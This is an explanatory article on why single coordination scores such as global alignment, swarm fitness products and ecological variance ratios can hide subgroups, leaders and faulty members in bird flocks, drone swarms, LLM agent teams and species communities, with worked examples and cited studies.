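# When aggregate coordination scores hide subgroups in multi-agent systems

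## What an aggregate score measures and what it leaves out

An aggregate score is a single number that describes how well a whole group coordinates or performs. Biologists use one to measure how closely the members of a flock align. Engineers use one to judge a robot swarm by its shared reward, or a team of AI agents by the share of tasks it completes. (An AI agent is a program, today usually built on a large language model, or LLM, that acts on its own and often exchanges messages with other agents.) These scores make it possible to compare large groups, and they are often accurate. But groups organised in different ways can have the same score. For example, a flock that moves as one body can score the same as one split into two factions or one that follows a few leaders. Someone overseeing a group may therefore have an accurate score and still misunderstand how the group is organised.

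### Three groups with the same alignment

A common alignment score is *global order*, written r. To compute it, draw each agent's heading as an arrow of length one, average all the arrows, and measure the length of the result:

r = | (1/N) Σ e^(iθ) |

Here N is the number of agents, θ is an agent's heading, and e^(iθ) represents the unit arrow pointing in that direction. The score r is 1 when every agent moves in the same direction and 0 when the headings cancel. It comes from *Novel type of phase transition in a system of self-driven particles*, by Vicsek, Czirók and colleagues, who used it to track simulated particles as they began moving in the same direction.

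Take three groups of 100 agents, each with r = 0.90.

In the scattered group, every agent has the same destination but steers slightly imprecisely, so headings vary around one shared direction in a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 26.3 degrees (0.459 radians). For a bell curve wrapped around a circle, r equals e^(−σ²/2), where σ is the standard deviation in radians, so r for this group is 0.90.

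In the split group, 50 agents go one way and 50 go another, 52 degrees apart. Each half moves at 25.8 degrees to the average direction. The sideways parts of their headings cancel, leaving a forward part of cos 25.8° = 0.90.

In the 95-to-5 group, 95 agents head north and five head south, so r is (95 − 5)/100 = 0.90.

The score of 0.90 doesn't show which fix a group needs. If these were delivery robots, the scattered group would need better compasses, the split group would need someone to check whether it had received two sets of orders, and the 95-to-5 group would need someone to find the five robots.

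### Terms for the structure inside a group

A *subgroup* is a set of agents more strongly tied to one another than to the rest, by some measure. The measure has to be stated because distance, heading, messages and statistical dependence can each pick out different sets. A *faction* is a subgroup whose direction, choice or goal differs from that of another subgroup. The split group has two factions of 50, the 95-to-5 group has one large faction and one small one, and the scattered group has none. A *partition* assigns every agent to exactly one subgroup. This is a simplification, because communities in real systems may share members, as *Community detection in graphs* (2009) points out.

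*Local order* is the same quantity as r, but calculated only over an agent and its neighbours. Suppose each agent has six neighbours. If the two halves of the split group travel well apart, local order is 1.00 almost everywhere, compared with roughly 0.91 in the scattered group. If the halves mingle at random, the split group's local order also drops to about 0.91, so the measure no longer distinguishes the two groups. The result also depends on the number of neighbours. Five southbound agents in a tight knot among northbound ones have a local order of (5 − 2)/7 = 0.43 when each has six neighbours, but 1.00 when each has only two. Even a good local measure can fail by itself. In *Local Agreement Does Not Imply Global Consensus in LLM Panels*, Hirota, Nadayanur Sathis Kanna and colleagues (2026) found panels of language models in which neighbours agreed closely while the panel as a whole had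 no common answer.

Headings show which agents act alike, but not whether they depend on one another. The usual measure of dependence is *mutual information*, which is how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose two agents, Ada and Ben, each choose left half the time and right half the time. Ben's choice then has one bit of uncertainty, the same as a fair coin flip. If Ben always copies Ada, seeing her choice removes all of that uncertainty, so the mutual information is 1 bit. It is about 0.53 bits if they agree 90 percent of the time, and 0 if they choose independently. If Ben always does the opposite of Ada, the mutual information is again 1 bit, even though they never agree. If both always go left, it is 0 even though they always agree, because there was no uncertainty to remove.

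Mutual information is also symmetric, so Ada's choice provides exactly as much information about Ben's as Ben's does about Ada's. A high value doesn't prove that they had any contact, because both may be obeying the same traffic light.

A *coalition* is a subgroup whose members depend on one another's behaviour or internal states, and do not merely act alike. *Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI* (Berg, Schneider and Bailey, 2026) looks for coalitions in hidden states, the numbers inside a neural network while it processes an input. The paper warns that shared prompts or inputs can also produce dependence between hidden states, so experimenters need controls before concluding that a coalition exists. It describes how sharply a partition divides a group with the *within/across ratio*, R, which is the average pairwise dependence inside subgroups divided by the average dependence between them.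 An R near 1 means that dependence is about as strong across the proposed boundary as within it.

Judging how far above 1 is far enough requires a *null model*, a randomised or structure-free version of the data that shows what a measure returns when no subgroups exist. The scattered group shows why this comparison is needed. If it is split at its average heading, the mean headings of the two sides lie about 42 degrees apart, not far from the 52 degrees of the genuinely split group. A method that must return two factions will do so even when none exist. *A guide to null models for animal social network analysis* recommends randomising only the feature of interest, often who associates with whom, and holding the rest constant, such as where observers saw each animal.

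*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) applies the idea to LLM agents that play a guessing game. Each agent proposes a whole number, the numbers must add up to a hidden target, and the group is told only whether its total is too high or too low. Riedl compares the real records with two kinds of shuffled record. One breaks the link between an agent's identity and its behaviour. The other shifts agents' histories in time relative to one another, which preserves each agent's habits but destroys any coordination between agents. A measure that scores as high on the shuffled records as on the real ones has not detected coordination.

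### Why the membership list drops out

A score assigns one number to each state of a group, and many states share the same number. This happens with r partly because r is calculated from a sum, which does not depend on which agent supplied which term. Any two agents can therefore swap headings without changing r. There are 75,287,520 ways to choose the five dissenters in the 95-to-5 group, and r is exactly 0.90 for all of them, so reporting more decimal places would not distinguish them.

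Scores that add up dependence over pairs also lose information because the total does not change when dependence moves from one pair to another. The table shows invented values of mutual information, in bits, among four agents, A to D.

| Arrangement | A–B | C–D | A–C | B–D | A–D | B–C | Total | R for the split AB / CD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tied to B, C tied to D | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.4 | 10 |
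| A tied to C, B tied to D | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.4 | 0.18 |
| All tied equally | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 2.4 | 1 |

An observer who sees only the total cannot distinguish between two different ways of pairing the agents, or tell either from a group with no pairs. Berg and colleagues found the same problem in a real language model, where a spectral method (one that looks for the weakest boundary in such a table) identified different teams even though the totals were nearly equal.

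An aggregate score leaves out more as groups grow. Twelve agents form 66 pairs, and fixing the total of the 66 pairwise values still leaves 65 of them free to vary. The agents can be split into two subgroups in 2,047 ways. (Each agent can go to either side, which gives 4,096 arrangements. The sides have no names, so this counts each split twice, and one of the remaining 2,048 leaves a side empty.) If any number of subgroups is allowed, there are more than 4.2 million ways to divide the agents.

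Subgroups hidden by an aggregate score can form spontaneously in simulated flocks. Topaz, Ziegelmeier and Halverson (2014), in *Topological Data Analysis of Biological Aggregation Models*, ran the Vicsek model with 300 particles at low density and little noise. Global order rose close to 1 and stayed there because the particles were all moving in the same direction. But a count of connected clusters, based on position and heading together, found several separate clusters that merged and broke up. At one stage, the most persistent count was two. A low score can also hide subgroups. Kikuchi and Iwamoto (2025), in *Intermediate Interaction Strategies for Collective Behavior*, simulated 100 particles in three dimensions and used a clustering algorithm to look for groups. At times when global order was low enough to suggest disorder, they found distinct sub-flocks with an internal order above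 0.8.

Even when alignment is complete, r does not show what the group decided. *Stabilizing Role of Uninformed Participants in Collective Decision Making* (Colombo, Eyrea Irazú and colleagues, 2026) models a group in which some members prefer direction A, others prefer direction B, and the rest have no preference. The group may settle on a heading in between, or all of it may go with one side. Because r is close to 1 in both cases, the model distinguishes them using the difference between the group's average alignment with A and its average alignment with B.

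Adding a second score is sometimes enough. *Cluster dynamics and cluster size distributions in systems of self-propelled particles* (2014) defines a *nematic* order parameter, which doubles every angle before averaging, so that north and south count as the same. It equals 1.00 for the 95-to-5 group, 0.66 for the scattered group and 0.62 for the split one, so it clearly distinguishes the first group but does much less to separate the other two. Volkening (2024), in *Methods for quantifying self-organization in biology*, recommends using several order parameters together for this reason.

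But Topaz and colleagues observe that many such scores were designed after researchers already knew which pattern they wanted to detect. For example, when agents circle in two opposed rings, their rotations cancel in the ordinary measure of angular momentum, so researchers added a version that ignores the direction of rotation. That version works well for rings, but an oversight team that does not know what structure to expect is better protected by searching directly for subgroups than by adding more special-purpose scores.

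### Why r cannot reveal a leader

*Hierarchy* means unequal, directed influence, in which some agents influence others more than those others influence them. *Anatomy of Leadership in Collective Behaviour* (Garland, Berdahl and colleagues, 2018) defines leadership in much the same way, as an individual's asymmetric potential to affect the paths of others. Leadership differs from dominance. *Why we live in hierarchies* (2017) stresses that followers in a leadership network follow unprompted, and that the animal in front need not be the one that wins fights.

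Global order at a given moment does not show which agents turned first, and neither does a record of r over time. Suppose 100 agents are heading north. If one turns east and the other 99 follow at the next step, r runs 1.00, 0.99, 1.00. If 99 turn east first and the last agent follows one step later, r takes exactly the same values, so the record cannot distinguish an agent that led the other 99 from one that followed them.

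To find a leader, an analyst has to keep the agents separate and compare one agent's earlier movement with the later movement of others. The result can depend on the time lag chosen. Garland and colleagues explain that too short a lag misses the response, while too long a lag makes every individual's influence look alike and random. In their example of a caribou migration, experienced animals may set the course over the whole journey while pregnant or nursing females lead the herd towards better forage along the way, so both groups lead, but on different timescales. Moving first is also weak evidence of leadership, because an agent may just have noticed a shared cue sooner.

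### What aggregate scores are good for

Aggregate scores are still useful, partly because they need little data. Computing r for 100 agents takes 100 headings, while a full table of pairwise dependence has 4,950 entries, each of which needs many observations to estimate. The scores also serve their original purpose well. Vicsek and colleagues lowered the noise in their model step by step and used the score to find the point where disorder gave way to common motion. Volkening likewise considers order parameters particularly useful for finding such transitions.

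Aggregate scores are also a sound basis for comparing runs. Kikuchi and Iwamoto averaged the final value of global order over 50 simulations at each setting and found that a roughly equal mix of two interaction rules aligned their particles best. *Silo-Bench* (2026), a test environment for teams of LLM agents, reports both a success rate and a partial-correctness score. The gap between them measures how much performance the agents lose in combining information they already hold, rather than in passing it around. Two well-chosen aggregates can therefore show which part of a process is failing, although neither identifies an agent.

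If r falls from 0.90 to 0.60, the agents' headings have changed, because any given arrangement has only one value of r. But the headings can also change completely while r stays at 0.90, so an alarm based on r can miss changes. A high r does limit how many agents can oppose the group. Among 100 agents with r = 0.90, at most five can be heading directly against the average direction. This limit is a proportion, so the number of opposing agents it allows grows with the group. In an otherwise aligned group of 10,000, five opposing agents leave r at 0.999, which most dashboards would round to 1.00.

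### Three strengths of evidence

It is easy to prove that an aggregate score could hide subgroups, but that does not show that one ever has. Evidence for claims that a score hides subgroups falls into three levels of strength.

The weakest evidence is a *constructed example*, such as the three groups with r = 0.90. It shows that the score could be insufficient, but not how often this happens.

An *experimental demonstration* is stronger, because someone has run a living, robotic or simulated system and found structure or behaviour that the score did not distinguish. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) had LLM agents play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which cheating benefits the individual and cooperation benefits the group, on the same networks that human volunteers had used. The model they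 selected roughly reproduced the human curve, with an early fall in cooperation and then a plateau. But individual behaviour varied less among the agents. On a regular grid, the standard deviation of personal cooperation rates was 0.170 for people and only 0.069 for agents. Average cooperation also differed somewhat, at 0.37 for people and 0.29 for agents, so the two populations produced similar curves but not identical scores. The results of such experiments depend on their set-up, and a simulation can show only what its rules allow.

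The strongest evidence is a *practical failure*, in which people relied on the score, drew a wrong conclusion about a real group, and acted on it or at least believed it. To establish one, an investigator needs the score as people saw it at the time, an independent record of the group's structure, and some sign that the score was what misled them. The last is hard to get because an organisation that missed a faction may have had the membership data all along and never looked at it. The clusters in the flocking simulations caused no one any loss, and none of those simulations comes near this standard.

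## Bird flocks and robot swarms: high alignment with leaders or separate groups

Homing pigeons are the best-documented case of leaders inside a well-aligned group. When a flock circles its loft, the birds' headings are almost the same, yet some birds regularly turn a fraction of a second before others. *Hierarchical group dynamics in pigeon flocks* (Nagy, Ákos and colleagues, 2010) measured these delays by fitting 13 pigeons with 16-gram GPS loggers that recorded their positions five times a second. The birds flew in flocks of up to ten, making 11 free flights around the loft and four homing flights from sites about 14 km away. The positions were accurate only to a metre or two, too coarse to map the flock's formation in detail. The loggers captured changes of direction much better, so the analysis relied on direction.

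### How a time delay identifies a leader

For each pair of birds, i and j, Nagy and colleagues calculated a correlation:

C_ij(τ) = ⟨v_i(t) · v_j(t + τ)⟩

Here v_i(t) is bird i's direction at time t, written as a vector of length one, and τ is a time lag. The dot product of two of these vectors is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The angle brackets mean an average over the whole flight.

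To find out which bird leads, the analyst compares i's direction at one moment with j's direction at the same moment and at several slightly earlier and later ones. Each lag gives one value of C, and the lag with the highest value is the pair's *directional correlation delay*. If the delay is positive, j's direction best matches the direction i had a moment before, so i counts as the leader. If it is negative, j does.

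Suppose a flock circles at 30 degrees per second, and bird j repeats each of bird i's turns 0.4 seconds later. At any moment j points 12 degrees behind i, so C at zero lag is cos 12° = 0.978. At a lag of 0.4 seconds, the directions match exactly and C is 1. The difference is small, but an average over thousands of measurements can reveal it. If both birds fly in a straight line, C is the same at every lag, so the method can find a leader only when the flock turns.

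A pair's delay means little if its correlation is low at every lag, so Nagy and colleagues kept only pairs whose highest correlation exceeded a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, 63 percent of the pairs had a clear leader and follower, and the average delay was 0.37 seconds (standard deviation 0.27). With a threshold of 0.9, the average delay was 0.32 seconds (standard deviation 0.20).

The analyst then combines the pairs by drawing an arrow from leader to follower for each pair that passes the threshold. The arrows form a hierarchy if they are *transitive*, meaning that if A leads B and B leads C, then A also leads C. Pairwise comparisons do not guarantee this, because C could lead A and close a loop, as in rock-paper-scissors. Only three of the 15 flights contained any loops, and on average 99 percent of a flight's arrows pointed the same way along the ranking. Random networks of arrows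 almost never had so few loops (P < 0.001), so the method would not produce such a ranking from just any set of pairs.

To rank the birds across flights, Nagy and colleagues used only pairs that had flown together at least twice and raised the threshold to 0.99. This left 24 arrows out of 36 possible pairs among nine birds, and the arrows again formed a hierarchy. Because they did not determine every bird's rank, the team also averaged each bird's delay relative to the rest of the flock. Bird A ranked first, 0.14 seconds ahead, and bird G ranked last, 0.20 seconds behind. Higher-ranked birds tended to fly nearer the front, with a correlation of 0.86 between rank and position.

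### What global order shows about the same flights

Delays this short have almost no effect on global order, r. If the nine ranked birds circled at 30 degrees per second, each with its average delay, their headings would span about 10 degrees and r would be 0.998. If the ranking were reversed, so that G turned first and A last, r would still be 0.998.

In *Intermittence and connectivity of interactions in pigeon flock flights*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) measured order with r and analysed the same 11 free flights, along with 30 flights by three other flocks. They describe the circling flocks as highly ordered, with almost synchronised velocities. Because the velocities were so similar, they subtracted the flock's average velocity from each bird's and compared the deviations. They counted two birds as interacting when their deviations matched closely, allowing a lag of up to one second.

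By this measure, a pigeon most often interacted with only one or two others and never with the whole flock at once. Its interactions lasted about 3.5 seconds, after which it flew independently for a while. The links at any one instant almost never connected all ten birds, but all ten were connected when Chen and colleagues combined the links from enough successive instants. A flock can therefore be highly ordered while many of its members are not responding to one another.

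### How stable the leaders are

A bird's average delay in free flights predicted its delay in homing flights fairly well, with a correlation of 0.80 across eight birds. But individual flights departed from the average ranking. In one free flight by ten birds, bird G ranked above both C and D, although it was last overall.

Leadership also seems to depend on what the flock is doing. Chen and colleagues describe two earlier analyses of pigeon flights. In free flights, the birds tended to follow the average of their neighbours on smooth paths and leaders at sudden turns. In homing flights, one long-term leader guided the smooth stretches, and a temporary leader took over at sudden turns. r does not show the leadership ranking, and a single ranking for a whole flight can miss these changes.

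It is hard to predict which birds will lead. Nagy and colleagues released birds alone to test whether leaders were better navigators, but the correlation was not significant, even after they excluded one bird that had flown an unusually long route. In *Lack of experience-based stratification in homing pigeon leadership hierarchies*, Watts, Pettit and colleagues (2016) built flocks in which half the birds knew the release site and half had never flown from it. The experienced birds did not, as a group, rank above the others. In another experiment, extra solo flights made selected pigeons more efficient navigators but did not reliably raise their leadership rank, and the order among the untrained birds stayed much the same.

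Dominance on the ground does not predict which pigeons lead in flight either. Biologists used computer vision to measure dominance and GPS to measure leadership in flight, and found two completely independent hierarchies. Dominant birds were more aggressive and had better access to food, but finding out which birds lead a flock requires measuring them in flight.

### Why a delay does not prove influence

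Suppose birds i and j both watch a third bird, k, and ignore each other. If i copies k's turns after 0.2 seconds and j copies them after 0.5 seconds, then j's turns follow i's by 0.3 seconds. The method would draw an arrow from i to j, although j would fly the same path if i were absent. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell whether a delay reflects a real leader and follower, a response to a third bird, or something more complicated. Thresholds and tests for loops do not solve the problem, because quick and slow responses to a shared cue also produce a strong, consistent ranking.

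Even when one bird does influence another, it may be simply because it flies faster. *Interaction rules underlying group decisions in homing pigeons* (2013) reports that birds with a faster ground speed when alone tended to lead when flying with others. In a simulation, a difference in speed was enough to make one bird lead, because the faster bird moved to the front and the other responded to its position. The paper argues that a range of speeds across a flock could produce the hierarchy that Nagy and colleagues found, though it does not claim that speed is the only cause. If so, the birds would not need to recognise a leader or agree to follow one.

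The pigeon data show clearly that birds in a well-ordered flock turn in a consistent sequence, but they are weaker evidence that the earlier birds cause the later ones to turn. A stronger test would be to change one bird's course and see which others respond.

### Pairs inside jackdaw flocks

Jackdaws, small members of the crow family, form lifelong pairs. *Costs and benefits of social relationships* (Ling, McIvor and colleagues, 2019) reports that wild jackdaws, tracked in three dimensions, flew in pairs within their flocks. The two birds in a pair moved as if a spring connected them. In the terms used here, each pair was a subgroup but not a faction, because it travelled in the same direction as the rest of the flock.

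The researchers identified the pairs from how they flew. In *Friends that fly places*, their account of the project, they say they believe these birds were long-term partners. Paired birds coordinated with about half as many neighbours as unpaired birds. They also flapped more slowly, at 4.49 wingbeats per second compared with 4.61, which may save energy.

Ling and colleagues report that six flocks were all highly aligned, with average polarisation (another name for global order) between 0.946 and 0.992. Two of the flocks had the same average, 0.984, but 108 of 316 birds were in pairs in one and 50 of 100 in the other. The flock with the highest order, 0.992, had 68 of its 113 birds in pairs, and the flock with the lowest, 0.946, had 56 of 81. Ling and colleagues found that more pairing went with somewhat lower order from moment to moment, but an observer could not work out from the flock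 averages how many birds were in pairs.

The pairs may affect the whole flock. Flocks with more pairs had a shorter *correlation length*, the distance over which birds' small departures from the average motion match. Ling and colleagues think this is likely to slow the spread of information, for example when a predator attacks. They inferred this effect from the correlations, so it remains a prediction.

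Local order would not have revealed the pairs either. In *Behavioural plasticity and the transition to order in jackdaw flocks* (2019), the same team sampled groups of one bird and its four nearest neighbours in flocks flying to their roosts. These groups were almost perfectly aligned, whether close together or far apart. The team attributes this partly to the birds' responses to one another and partly to outside influences, since all the birds were heading for the same roost. The pairs were distinguished by how the two birds' distance and acceleration changed together, which neither global nor local order measures.

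### Swarms that split while staying aligned

Robots can have high global order even when they have lost contact with each other. Suppose 100 drones fly north on one side of a hill and 100 fly north on the other. Their global order r is 1 however far apart the groups are, because r is calculated only from headings.

Beuria (2026), in *Self-Healing Coordination in Cognitive Swarm Agents with Bloch-Type Perceptual Memory*, simulated this problem with 200 drones migrating through rows of obstacles. Each drone responded to others within nine distance units, avoided collisions and steered in a shared migration direction. That shared direction helps explain why order stayed high, because drones steering in the same direction would be well aligned even if they ignored one another entirely.

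Beuria used two further measures. *Local coherence* is the length of the average heading of each drone's neighbours. It is much like local order but excludes the drone itself. The *largest-cluster fraction* is found by linking every two drones in range of each other (within nine units) and dividing the size of the largest set connected by these links by 200. The table gives the results of one run of 10,000 time steps.

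| Measure | Data needed | Average | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global order | Headings | 0.956 | 0.815 |
| Local coherence | Headings and who is in range | 0.993 | 0.956 |
| Largest-cluster fraction | Who is in range | 0.711 | 0.420 |

At the worst moment, the largest connected group held only 84 of the 200 drones. Local coherence never fell below 0.956, because the drones in each separate group were still aligned with their neighbours. The measure also omits any drone with no neighbours and always gives a drone with exactly one neighbour a score of 1, since a single arrow has length one whichever way it points.

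Beuria counted the swarm as split when its largest cluster held less than 85% of the agents. The run lasted 500 time units and had five splits, and the swarm recovered from four. The first split lasted from time 25.5 to 83.7. Someone who looked only at global order would have concluded that the migration was well coordinated throughout.

The study's main aim was to test whether a form of memory helps drones regroup. Over 30 shorter runs of each design, swarms with the full memory system recovered from 18 of 23 splits (78 percent), and swarms without it recovered from 13 of 19 (68 percent). The gap is smaller than its standard error, so the recovery counts are weak evidence that memory helps. There is much stronger evidence that a swarm can remain highly aligned while split into separate groups, although it comes from a simulation with obstacles placed to cause splits.

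The largest-cluster fraction is itself an aggregate score. A value of 0.5 could mean two groups of 100 drones, or one group of 100 and 100 isolated drones. The fraction can also change abruptly. If one drone between two equally large groups is within range of both, the fraction is 1, but it drops to about 0.5 when that drone moves out of range of either group.

A measure called the *spectral gap* can detect such a weak connection before it breaks. A small gap means the network has a bottleneck or has nearly split. Giardini, Hardy and daCunha (2026), in *Evolved Collectives Combine Complex Internal Representations with Simple Outputs*, calculated the gap for simulated swarms by giving every pair of agents a link that weakens with distance. Some of their swarms contained streams moving in opposite directions, which made global order misleadingly low, so they assessed alignment with the nematic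 measure, which treats opposite headings as the same. Neither the spectral gap nor the nematic measure lists the members of each group, so an operator who wants to reunite a swarm still needs the map of connections.

### Why one score was not enough for a drone flock

Real drones must also avoid collisions. In *Optimized flocking of autonomous drones in confined environments* (2018), Vásárhelyi, Virágh and colleagues flew 30 quadcopters outdoors at up to 8 metres per second, with no central controller. The drones had to stay inside a virtual arena about 200 to 260 metres wide and, in some flights, avoid virtual obstacles. A perfectly aligned flock can fly into a wall, so alignment alone was not enough to judge whether such a flight was safe.

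The team first tuned the drones' 11 control settings in simulation. They used an evolutionary algorithm, which tries many settings, keeps the best and varies them. It ran 15,000 ten-minute simulations of 100 drones for each tuning run, and ranked the settings by a single score, F:

F = F_speed · F_coll · F_disc · F_cluster · F_wall · F_corr

The six parts, each ranging from 0 to 1, measure whether the drones fly at the intended speed, keep a safe distance from one another, stay in contact with at least one other drone, avoid forming very small clusters, stay clear of walls, and align with others in their cluster. Multiplying the parts prevents a good result on one from making up for a bad result on another. If five parts are 1 and the sixth is 0.1, the average is 0.85 but the product is 0.1.

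The alignment part does not measure disagreement between clusters. Vásárhelyi and colleagues reasoned that in a large area, several well-aligned clusters may be an acceptable form of flocking even if the clusters fly in different directions. They therefore compared each drone only with others in its own cluster, and required clusters to contain more than a fifth of the drones. By these criteria, 100 drones in two clusters of 50 flying in opposite directions could get full marks, although their global order would be 0. This scoring may be fine for drones that only have to fly safely, but not for drones that must arrive together.

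The best settings scored 0.92 at 4 metres per second, 0.87 at 6 and 0.80 at 8. In these runs, four of the six parts of the score were exactly 1. The other two, speed and alignment, were lower because a flock unavoidably loses some of both when it turns at a wall. In 100 repeat simulations at each speed, average scores fell to between 0.73 and 0.81, and there were occasional collisions.

The combined score had allowed this because its collision part had to decline gradually, so that the algorithm could detect small improvements in poor settings. A few collisions therefore lowered the score only slightly, and the algorithm favoured dense flocks, which were better connected and better aligned but had less room for error. The team knew that real drones must not collide at all, so they increased the repulsion between drones by hand before the outdoor flights. This is close to a practical failure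 of an aggregate score, but the engineers understood the score's weakness and corrected for it in time.

For the real flights, Vásárhelyi and colleagues separately plotted alignment within clusters, average speed, the average distance between nearest neighbours, and the smallest distance between any two drones. They also measured how strongly the flock circled the centre of the arena, from −1 for clockwise to 1 for anticlockwise. In one flight, the drones crossed the arena diagonally and turned back at its corners, and alignment and speed dropped sharply at each turn. In another, they circled steadily and the measures hardly changed. Both flights were safe, so an alarm set off by low alignment would have gone off repeatedly during the first flight's normal turns. When obstacles broke up the pattern in a third flight, alignment and speed fell, but the smallest distance between drones did not,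 which showed that the flock was still flying safely.

### How one faulty robot can hold back a swarm

Engineers often expect swarms to cope well with faults, because a swarm has many similar robots and can work without some of them. Winfield and Nembrini observed in *Safety in Numbers* (2006) that researchers asserted this more often than they supported it with evidence or analysis.

A simple reliability estimate shows why the expectation is attractive. Suppose each robot has a 10 percent chance of failing during a mission, and the swarm needs at least half of its robots to succeed. If failures are independent and failed robots don't disrupt the others, a swarm of 10 succeeds about 99.985 percent of the time, and a swarm of 20 more than 99.9999 percent of the time. The estimate treats the robots as interchangeable, so only the number still working matters.

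But a robot can fail partly, for example when its motors stop but it keeps sending signals. Its neighbours still detect it as a member of the swarm. If their rules keep them close to other members, they may stay near the broken robot, which then anchors them in place.

This reverses the effect of size, so adding robots can make a swarm less reliable. Suppose one failure in five is of this kind, giving each robot a 2 percent chance of becoming an anchor, and suppose a single anchor is enough to stop the swarm. The chance of having no anchor is 82 percent for 10 robots, 67 percent for 20 and 13 percent for 100. These figures are invented, and a large swarm might pull away from one anchor.

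Bjerknes and Winfield (2013), in *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*, combined a reliability model with experiments in which they deliberately caused failures, using a task that depended on the robots' interactions. With the most harmful kind of partly failed robot present, the swarm's reliability fell quickly as its size increased. This result concerns the worst case on one task, so it does not mean that every large swarm is fragile, but it does show that the number of working robots can be a misleading measure of the swarm's reliability. Millard (2016), in *Exogenous Fault Detection in Swarm Robotic Systems*, draws the same distinction between robots that fail completely, which do little harm to a swarm, and robots that fail partly, which can cause problems that extra robots do not solve.

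A score for the whole swarm, such as its speed towards a target, may show that the swarm has stalled. To fix the problem, an operator or the swarm itself has to find the faulty robot, which requires data on each robot. *Anticipating Degradation* (2025) points out that many faults develop gradually, and tests a method that deals with them before they hinder the swarm. In almost all the cases tested, this method performed as well as or better than one that dealt with faults only after they appeared.

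## Ecological monitoring: steady totals over diverging populations

A meadow can produce about the same weight of plants every year while its species trade places, some doing well in wet years and others in dry ones. Ecologists call this *compensation*. In the opposite pattern, *synchrony*, the species rise and fall together, and the meadow's total swings with them. Ecologists often use one number, the *variance ratio*, to distinguish the two:

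variance ratio = (variance of the community's total) / (sum of its members' variances)

Variance measures how far a quantity swings around its average. *A new variance ratio metric to detect the timescale of compensatory dynamics* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2020) explains that a variance ratio above 1 indicates synchrony and a ratio below 1 indicates compensation. If the species fluctuate independently, the ratio is 1, so ecologists commonly read a value of 1 as no net coordination. But a community of two opposed blocs can also have a ratio of 1.

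### Two opposed blocs with a ratio of 1

*Covariance* is positive when two species tend to be plentiful in the same years, and negative when one tends to be plentiful while the other is scarce. The variance of a total is the sum of the members' variances plus twice the sum of their pairwise covariances. The ratio is therefore 1 whenever the covariances sum to zero, even if none of them is zero.

Suppose four species, A to D, each have a variance of 1. A and B have a covariance of +0.8, as do C and D, and each of the other four pairs has a covariance of −0.4. The positive covariances add up to 1.6 and the negative ones to −1.6, so they cancel. The variance of the total is therefore 4, the same as the sum of the species' variances, and the ratio of the two is 1. Four species that varied independently would have the same ratio, but here A and B tend to rise together in the years when C and D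 fall.

An ecologist who already knew the blocs could detect the pattern by applying the ratio twice. The combined total of A and B has a variance of 1 + 1 + 2(0.8) = 3.6, so the ratio inside that bloc is 3.6/2 = 1.8, which indicates synchrony. If each bloc counts as a single member, the ratio is 4/(3.6 + 3.6) = 0.56, which indicates compensation. The overall ratio is the product of these two ratios, which is 1 because the synchrony inside the blocs exactly offsets the opposition between them.

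Two other popular indices also fail to distinguish the two blocs from four unrelated species. The first averages each species' correlation with the sum of all the others. Each species' covariance with the rest is 0.8 − 0.4 − 0.4 = 0, so this index is 0, as it is for unrelated species. The second divides the total's variance by the square of the summed standard deviations, which gives 4/16 = 0.25 in both cases. *Measuring change in biological communities*, a guide to such methods, treats a summed covariance of zero as a sign that nothing is changing, although all four species in this example are changing.

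A steady total does not prove that species are offsetting one another. *Species Accumulation Stabilizes the Synchronous Responses to the Environment of Vertebrate Communities Worldwide* found that in 46 percent of the communities it analysed, small differences between species steadied the total even though the species were positively correlated on average. With enough species, individual ups and downs partly average out.

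A wetland on the French Atlantic coast may contain two blocs like those in the example. *Looking for compensation at multiple scales in a wetland bird community* (Barraquand, Picoche and colleagues, 2022) analysed 35 years of monthly counts from a 120-hectare reserve. Waders there feed on mudflats and do better when the water is low, while ducks and other waterfowl prefer it higher. The index for the 60 most common birds showed no compensation from year to year, and species within each group tended to rise and fall together. But the total counts of waders and waterfowl moved in opposite directions in winter. This opposition was not statistically significant, and the test had little power to detect it with only two groups.

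Barraquand and colleagues also simulated two groups that respond in opposite ways to the same condition, such as water level. The more strongly the groups responded, the less compensation the community-wide index indicated. A strong response pushes the groups apart but also makes the species within each group more alike, and the second effect masks the first.

### Moving together in the short run and apart in the long run

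Species can also move together on some timescales and offset one another on others. To show this, Zhao and colleagues built five artificial populations that shared a small three-year cycle. Each population also had a ten-year cycle, three times as large, that peaked at a random time. The variance ratio was 1.064, which suggests almost no coordination.

They then used Fourier analysis, which breaks a record into cycles of different lengths, to calculate a separate ratio for each timescale. The ordinary ratio is a weighted average of these, and each weight is the share of the populations' variance at that timescale. Variance grows with the square of a cycle's size, so the ten-year cycles had nine times the variance of the three-year cycles, or 90 percent of the whole. Five identical cycles have a ratio of 5. The ten-year cycles partly cancelled and had a ratio of about 0.627:

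0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 0.627 = 1.064

A real grassland plot at Jasper Ridge in California had a similar pattern. Its ordinary ratio was 0.457, which an ecologist would read as clear compensation. The species did compensate for one another over periods of four years or more, but over shorter periods the ratio was above 1, so they tended to have good and bad years together. Anyone who judged the risk of one very bad year from the ordinary ratio would have underestimated it.

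Zhao and colleagues tested whether the difference between timescales could be due to chance by shuffling the order of the years 1,000 times while keeping each year's species counts together. None of the shuffled records had a difference as large as the real one. Shuffling does not change the ordinary ratio, which does not depend on the order of the years.

The researchers chose this plot as an illustration, and it was not typical. They studied 150 plots at six American grasslands, and the ordinary ratio was below 1 in 73 percent of them. At two sites, compensation was stronger over long periods than over short ones. The other four showed no clear site-wide difference, and no site as a whole switched from clear compensation to clear synchrony. The single ratio was therefore a fair summary of most sites, though not of every plot. Simulations in *The long and the short of it* suggest that its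 errors lean towards slow influences, since traditional measures often gave these more weight and could miss fast ones.

### Mapping which places move together

The same problem arises when ecologists compare places instead of species. They have usually measured how synchrony between populations weakens with distance. *The geography of spatial synchrony* (Walter, Sheppard and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of populations on two sides of a mountain range. If each side has its own weather, populations on the same side will be closely synchronised, but a graph of synchrony against distance will mix the two sides and make synchrony look weak everywhere.

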